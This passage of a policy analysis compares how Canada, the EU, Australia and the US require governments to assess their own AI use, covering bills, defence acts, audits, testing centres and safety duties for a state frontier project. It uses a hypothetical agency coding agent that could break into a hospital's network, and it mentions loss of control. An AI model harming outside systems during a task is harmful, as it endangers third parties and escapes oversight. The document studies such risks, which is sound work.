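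The department reported that the model was right 90% of the time about claims with no change, and said the worst outcome was to miss someone who was owed more money. Officers check a random sample of closed cases and recalculate a claim if the person asks. But notice isn't required for a Level I system, so a person who was underpaid may have no reason to ask.

A more basic weakness of the questionnaire is that officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer. This is nearly the opposite of *Bridges*, where not knowing about a risk was unlawful.

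Canada's federal police use software called Griffeye to find images of child abuse among the millions of files on seized computers. It groups similar faces and flags files for an investigator to look at first. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe the software as "already in Use" and put it at 39 points, or Level II. The police answered no when asked whether they had a documented process to test for bias. That answer earned no points for reducing risk, but it didn't raise the level or stop the software. The stakes differ from those in Cardiff because the software sorts evidence and doesn't pick people out of a crowd. The case for using it is also strong, since delay can leave a child with an abuser. But the directive separately requires bias testing before launch, and the questionnaire has no way to enforce that.

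The directive doesn't cover several bodies. The tax agency is exempt under its own statute, and the armed forces don't meet the legal definition of a department, though the defence department does. National security systems are also exempt, but the guide advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without harming national security. It suggests, for example, withholding sensitive details and still completing the rest of the review. This advice isn't binding, but it separates the need for secrecy from the need for review more clearly than OMB's blanket exemption does.

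Only the Treasury Board can enforce the directive directly. Someone who has lost a benefit or a visa can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but the court will look mainly at whether it was reasonable and fair. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the court rejected a complaint about the software immigration staff had used to process a work permit application, because an officer had made the decision.

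Few departments published assessments in the early years. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18, about five years after the directive began. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. By contrast, the government's first AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of these were for internal use, so most probably didn't need an assessment. But without a list of the systems the directive covers, outsiders can't tell how many assessments are missing. Das and colleagues also criticise the register for describing what the tools do but not how much discretion and training staff have or how uncertain the results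 are.

In an unpublished review, the government's own reviewers considered the directive too narrow and warned that this could damage public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*.

### The European Union: a broad duty that hasn't started

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI, but Article 27 is aimed mainly at public bodies that use it. Before its first use of a high-risk system, a public body must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. It has to describe:

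- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants, and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but Article 27 doesn't cover it. As with OMB's test, a listed use can be exempt if the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The EU doesn't allow this exception for any listed system that profiles people. A tool that scores claimants for fraud would therefore normally count as high-risk, even if an officer always made the final decision.

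The public body writes the assessment itself and sends the results to a national regulator, which doesn't have to approve them. Anyone who thinks a body has broken the Act can complain to the regulator. Each country decides whether its regulator may fine public authorities.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this narrower than the American exemption. If border police and an intelligence service shared a traveller-screening tool, the border police's use would still fall under the Act, whereas in the United States the intelligence use might exempt the whole system. Still, EU countries are responsible for their own national security, and a government could try to exempt a policing tool by describing it as a national security system.

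There is almost no evidence yet about compliance, because the duty hasn't taken effect. It was due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards weren't ready, and it is hard to comply with a rule before anyone has settled how to measure compliance. But public bodies can install many systems during the sixteen-month delay, and the original Act already gave them until August 2030 to bring older ones into compliance.

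The assessment became mandatory earlier for one use, live facial recognition by police. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using the technology in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. Even then, they must first complete the assessment and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. Under this rule, South Wales Police could not have scanned a shopping street for every suspect in its area.

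In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the country's public register. The Netherlands had taken these risks more seriously than most countries after its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so other EU governments may well be less prepared on average.

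### Australia: a policy with the widest trigger

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, issued its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government in 2024. It required agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement about their use of AI. A new version, which took effect on 15 December 2025, also requires them to keep an internal register and assess the impact of certain uses.

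Agencies must assess an AI use if it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence an administrative decision, would put the public in direct contact with AI without human review, or is part of a very expensive project. They had a year to start assessing new uses and have until the end of April 2027 for existing ones. High-risk uses need oversight from a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year. Assessments don't need approval from an outside body, and the policy gives the public no right to enforce it.

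The policy doesn't apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, though they may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The exemption covers the whole defence portfolio, including its ordinary business software. OMB's rules do cover such software in the American defence department.

It is too early to judge how well the assessments work, but a February 2025 report by the Australian National Audit Office gives some reason for doubt. The tax office hadn't completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its AI models in use, even though its own rule required them.

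The policy's focus on AI leaves another gap. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency averaged people's yearly income to claim that they had been overpaid, and issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Because the scheme used simple arithmetic, an AI policy wouldn't have covered it. Canada's directive might have, since the averaging replaced an officer's judgement and had no proper basis in law.

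### Does any of these rules respond to capability?

Of the four, only the EU has a binding law that ties duties to a model's capability, but those duties fall on the developer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a rough measure of capability. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that covers cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

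This would give a Dutch benefits office some protection, since someone would have to examine Astra's hacking ability before the office could buy it. But Article 27 requires the office to assess only its own use of the model and the people affected by that use. The office doesn't have to obtain the developer's test results or consider them when it gives the model access to a network.

Canada's questionnaire asks what a system can do, in broad categories such as recognising images or generating content. The answer was worth no points in the older version. The section on the system is now worth up to 17 points, but a department could still rate a tool without asking whether the model behind it can break into computers. AIGS Canada, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked the government to require a "safety case" for advanced systems in its submission *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated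 Decision-Making* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and nuclear power and aviation already use them.

No British statute requires a department to consult the AI Security Institute's findings before buying a model.

Canada's directive wouldn't normally apply to the American benefits office's coding agent, because the agent repairs old software and makes no decisions about people. The job isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and Britain's equality duty has little bearing on an attack on a stranger's network. Australia's policy could apply, because an agent that might damage other people's systems could plausibly cause "more than insignificant harm". An Australian office would then have to assess the agent, but no court enforces the policy, and the government could replace it without a vote in Parliament.

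## What has been proposed to write AI safety into agency mandates?

Congress has not passed a statute that makes every federal agency check the safety of its AI. A Senate committee approved a bill to do this in 2024, the PREPARED for AI Act, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress has since added some AI safety duties through the yearly defence act, mostly for the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Other proposals include a statute for the government's testing centre, AI impact statements, compulsory audits and safety rules for a government-run AI project.

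### What an effective amendment has to specify

Earlier amendments suggest that a new word in a purpose clause changes little unless someone outside the agency can hold officials to it. An effective amendment therefore has to specify five things:

- a trigger, meaning the purchase, use or capability that starts the duty;
- a duty, meaning the step officials must take, and whether they may go ahead after a bad result;
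- a reviewer, with or without the power to refuse;
- exemptions, including who grants them and when they end;
- a remedy if the agency skips the step.

OMB's usual trigger, a decision about people, can miss a frontier coding agent with access to a benefits office's network. A trigger based on what the model can do would cover that agent, but someone would have to measure capability and keep the threshold up to date.

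### The PREPARED for AI Act

The fullest draft of an overlay statute for AI is the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*, which Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced in June 2024. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2024), in *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)*, justified the bill with examples of people harmed by automated systems. An addiction-risk model led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers, and a poor machine translation contributed to an Afghan refugee losing an asylum claim.

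The version that the committee approved treats uses of AI in four ways:

| Kind of use | Examples or test | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Reading emotions from faces, inferring someone's race or politics from biometric data and acting on it, discriminatory social scoring | Not build, buy or use it |
| High risk | The AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, or one that substantially affects safety | Add contract terms, collect documents, complete checks before use and monitor afterwards |
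| Other | Everything else | Identify the purpose, benefits and risks, and review them periodically |
| Extremely low risk | A council of chief AI officers would propose the test | Nothing extra; the council would look for ways to speed up these uses |

The proposal in the third row goes further than OMB's current rules because every use would get at least a brief review. But its test for high risk uses the same "principal basis" wording that let many agencies remove labels in 2025, so the coding agent would probably still avoid the full review.

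Before buying AI for a high-risk use, an agency would need contract terms that made the seller:

- disclose the system's intended purpose and potential risks;
- report harmful outcomes, with their cause and the relevant data;
- use the latest version of NIST's risk framework;
- keep non-public government data apart from other data.

The contract would also have to provide for continuing tests. The term on NIST's framework would make voluntary guidance binding on sellers without giving NIST any new power. Sellers would have to describe their training data, test methods and the system's known limitations, and the agency's chief AI officer would decide whether the description was good enough.

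The agency would then test the system in real conditions, train its staff and set rules for human involvement. It would also have to give reasonable plain-language notice of decisions that AI helped to make. OMB no longer requires this notice. Finally, the agency would decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If they didn't, and the agency couldn't reduce the risks, it "may decide to reevaluate the use case indefinitely". A judge might infer that the agency couldn't go ahead, but OMB's current rule is stronger because it tells agencies to stop using such a system.

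The bill's reporting rules deal better with danger to outsiders. OMB would have to set up reporting of "adverse outcomes" from any AI that agencies obtain or use, whatever its risk class. The definition includes behaviour that materially damages property or disrupts critical infrastructure. If the benefits office's agent broke into a hospital's network and disrupted the hospital's work, the attack would very likely count, though the report would come after the damage.

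The waiver rules are also stricter than OMB's. Only the agency head or a designated deputy could waive a check before use, on the two grounds OMB recognises or for national security. The agency would have to send the waiver to Congress and OMB within 15 days, with a plan for complying. After a year, it would have to comply or stop using the system. The rules on use contain no blanket exemption for national security systems, so an intelligence agency would have to justify each waiver separately. The committee exempted independent regulators, which the original bill had covered. Minor software updates would be exempt from the risk evaluation and documentation rules, but the chief AI officer could overrule that exemption.

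The bill is weakest on review and enforcement. An agency's chief AI officer and an internal board would do most of the checking, although GAO would report every year on whether agencies were classifying their AI uses properly. The original text required OMB to "ensure" that agencies complied, but the committee changed this to "facilitate". The bill includes no penalty and no new right to sue, but someone with a concrete injury could still ask a court to order a missing test.

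The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill by eight votes to three on 31 July 2024. No Republican on the committee voted for it, despite Tillis's support, and four more recorded their opposition by proxy. The committee didn't file its report until 16 December, 18 days before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

Two other bills from the same Congress also failed. In the House, the *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* would have added a purpose clause on agencies' AI to federal information law. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the clause's first purpose was action consistent with the Constitution and other law, including on free speech, privacy and civil rights. A court could interpret such a clause, but it would still need to be accompanied by an operative duty. In the Senate, judging by its section headings,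 S. 3312 relied on recommendations to agencies about managing the risks of high-impact AI, with OMB overseeing the response.

Many of the PREPARED Act's requirements resemble those in OMB's earlier memorandum of March 2024. OMB's current guidance is therefore the closest thing the bill has to a successor, and a President can have it rewritten. Several broad AI bills from 2026 emphasise testing centres, research and the workforce more than a general duty on agencies.

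### The defence acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Most successful federal legislation on AI since ChatGPT's release has been part of the yearly defence act, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the nearest thing to a general AI review in any defence statute. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets four deadlines for the defence secretary:

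1. Set up a team from across the department by 1 June 2026.
2. Name organisations to lead on different applications of AI by 1 January 2027.
3. Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027.
4. Assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028.

The framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's other functions, and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The 500-user threshold is a poor measure of danger because it would exclude a targeting tool with 40 users, while a widely used personnel system could qualify.

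Section 1533 doesn't stop the department from using a system before it is assessed, or require the department to fix or switch off a system that does badly. The review is internal, led by the department's own chief digital and AI officer. The main outside pressure comes from briefings to Congress after each step. The team ends in December 2030, but the secretary must first choose another part of the department to take over.

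A President can't rescind Section 1533, which gives it one big advantage over the framework President Biden issued for national security AI. But WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that Congress didn't ask for a list of prohibited and high-risk uses like the one in Biden's framework.

The act also contains narrower duties:

| Section | Who must act | What Congress required |
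|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Defence department | A security policy for all its AI within 180 days, covering attacks, poisoned data and unauthorised access |
| 1513 | Defence department | Security standards for AI it buys, which will become contract requirements |
| 1535 | Senior defence officials | A committee to plan for artificial general intelligence, including how to reduce its risks |
| 1061 | Defence department | More information for Congress about autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis |
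| 6601 | NSA | Guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries |
| 6602 | Each intelligence agency | Tracking of the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI it buys or builds |
| 6603 | Intelligence community | Testing standards for common uses of AI, and policies on hosting public models on classified networks |

Sections 6602 and 6603 matter because OMB exempts intelligence agencies from its rules altogether. Congress has now told those agencies to evaluate safety, even if their founding statutes don't mention it. WilmerHale notes that Section 6602 gives them little guidance on how, so an agency could comply by running a thorough test or by filling out a short form.

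Kraus suspects that the department will carry out Section 1533 less cautiously than the text suggests. The department's AI strategy calls for weighing risks as if the country were at war, and Defence Secretary Hegseth has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down. Hegseth and Congress agree more closely on security. The act's firmest rule on AI products restricts them by origin, banning the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from the department, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

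By July 2026 the House and the Senate each had a version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Field (2026) saw in both an effort to limit the Pentagon's power over policy (*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators are still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

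The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, partly because the two parties disagree about how much to spend. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive on 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse. Section 1533's deadlines will still apply.

### A statute for the testing centre

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give CAISI, NIST's testing centre, a basis in statute, which it now lacks. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in February with another Republican and two Democrats. NIST would have to establish the centre within 90 days, and a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by memo.

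The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI. It could examine systems using public information or information volunteered by developers. It would also study safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and produce resources for agencies to use in their own tests.

The bill would protect a useful institution, but it doesn't require anyone to use the centre's work. A benefits office could still buy Astra without reading any of the centre's test results. The most useful addition would be a short sentence in purchasing law requiring buyers to obtain and consider any results the centre had. This would cost little, since the centre would already have done the testing.

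House members have made similar proposals. Rep. Lieu's bill opens with a section on the centre. Rep. Obernolte's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, has sections on testbeds that closely match those in Young's bill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger mandate in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an energy department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The testing requirement is tied to capability, the reviewer is outside the company, and the penalty is substantial. But the bill regulates developers, so the office that later used the model would still need a separate duty to review its own use.

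### CalCompute

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose founding purpose includes advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The cluster doesn't exist yet, and the state would try to place it within the University of California. The law is best known for making large developers publish their safety plans.

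The law creates a 14-member group of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to design the cluster. The group's report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover the cluster's cost, how it would be run and how projects would be chosen. This part of SB 53 takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

CalCompute has a purpose clause that mentions safety, but no specific test for a researcher who wants to train a model with dangerous abilities. Its designers could add one, for example by requiring a safety plan for any project that uses more than a certain amount of computing. This would be fairly easy now, because a host can attach conditions to computer time before anyone depends on it. The legislature would still need to put the condition into law if it wanted later managers to keep it.

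### An AI impact statement

Some scholars want agencies to publish an impact statement before using AI, as NEPA requires for projects that significantly affect the environment. Andrew Selbst proposed this for predictive policing in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). In 2018, Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, extended the idea to public agencies in general. Under their plan, an agency would assess and disclose a system before buying it, take public comments, give outside researchers access, and let people challenge a poor assessment.

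For a coding agent, such a statement could describe the model's known hacking abilities, the networks it could reach and how quickly staff could stop it. The comparison with alternatives might be the most valuable part, because an office might find that a less capable model, or a separate copy of the software, would do nearly as well.

The usual objection is that NEPA brings paperwork, delay and lawsuits. Full environmental statements often take years, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. Officials who fear a lawsuit may write longer documents without making better decisions. The few employees who understand AI would then spend their time on the document instead of testing the system.

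Supporters can reply that few actions need a full environmental statement or end up in court, and that testing software takes less time than studying a river valley. GSA could publish one statement on Astra's general abilities, and each office could add a few pages about its own use. Congress could set a deadline of weeks, limit the time for lawsuits, and let low-risk uses continue while a case is pending.

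These replies are reasonable, but each has a drawback. Agencies might put coding agents in an exempt class. A shared statement would become misleading when the developer changed the model. Limiting lawsuits would weaken the pressure that gave environmental specialists influence inside agencies. The proposal is easiest to defend if it covers only a narrow set of systems, such as agents that can act on outside networks, since a chatbot that drafts newsletters has little need for a published study of alternatives.

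Congress would also have to decide who could enforce the duty. People who fear a cyberattack usually lack standing, but in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Supreme Court let voters sue over information a statute entitled them to see. Suits under a law that clearly gave the public a right to the statement would have a better chance than suits over the privacy assessments Congress required in 2002.

### Audits as a condition of purchase

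Another approach is to buy only from developers that have passed an independent audit. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that the government require sound AI assurance practices from its suppliers. It separately supported independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems, and said the government could encourage or require such evaluation.

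Developers have since accepted part of this in principle. In September 2026, major technology companies promised President Trump that they would monitor safety internally and undergo outside reviews, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Trump called the promise "morally binding". A purchasing rule would add a practical consequence by denying government sales to companies that skipped the reviews.

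FedRAMP already uses a similar method for cloud security. A company normally hires an accredited assessor, and agencies rely on the results. For AI, the sale would trigger the audit, so the audit could cover a model's dangerous capabilities however the buyer planned to use it. A benefits office, for example, wouldn't need its own experts on hacking.

An auditor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. The government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or paying them from a common fee. No settled standard exists for what a frontier model must pass. Small developers would also find audits harder to afford. The audit would need updating when the model changed, and it couldn't show whether an office's own access controls were adequate, so it would work better alongside a review of the particular use than in place of one.

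A President could probably require such audits through purchasing policy, but a statute would last longer and be harder to challenge.

### Safety duties for a government-run frontier project

An agency that trained its own frontier model would have no outside seller to audit. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission called for funding, long contracts and priority access to supplies, but set no safety conditions. By contrast, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that several countries run a single secure, safety-focused project and ban other advanced AI development.

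Their plan depends on an international agreement that looks very distant, but Congress could put safety duties into a purely American project. A founding statute might require tests before each large training run and again before staff used a new model internally. A board with its own security-cleared experts could check compliance, as one already does for nuclear weapons sites. Congress would have to decide whether the board could stop a run or only publish an objection. It would also have to state that the national security exemption didn't apply, or the project could be outside most existing reviews from the start.

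People who think the country is in a race would object that a rival won't wait for the board's review. That is a strong reason to set short deadlines and have reviewers work inside the project, but a weaker reason to omit the safety duty, because a project that lost control of its model, or had it stolen, would also lose the race. Congress could add these duties most easily at the start, before the project has a director, a budget and a schedule to defend.

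### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the Office of Personnel Management, according to The Tribune. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the President also wants it to deal with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. STL.News (2026) describes it as a task force and says the announcement gave it no broad regulatory powers.

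The Force has 120 days to report. The Wall Street Journal's account of its task appears in several other outlets:

- It must assess AI's risks and what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.
- It will examine existing statutes and possible steps by Congress, Yeni Şafak reports.
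- Its charter tells it to review how the government learns about AI-related hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

None of these items specifically covers agencies' own use of AI, though the review of statutes could. Officials told the Journal that risks would still be managed mainly through industry. The justice department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", a phrase from its founding memo quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A safety duty on agencies wouldn't necessarily conflict with that aim, because it would bind the government as a customer and wouldn't regulate private sales.

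If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, about four weeks after Democrats take control of Congress. Hindustan Times reports that the Force may get more time, or an existing agency could take over its work.
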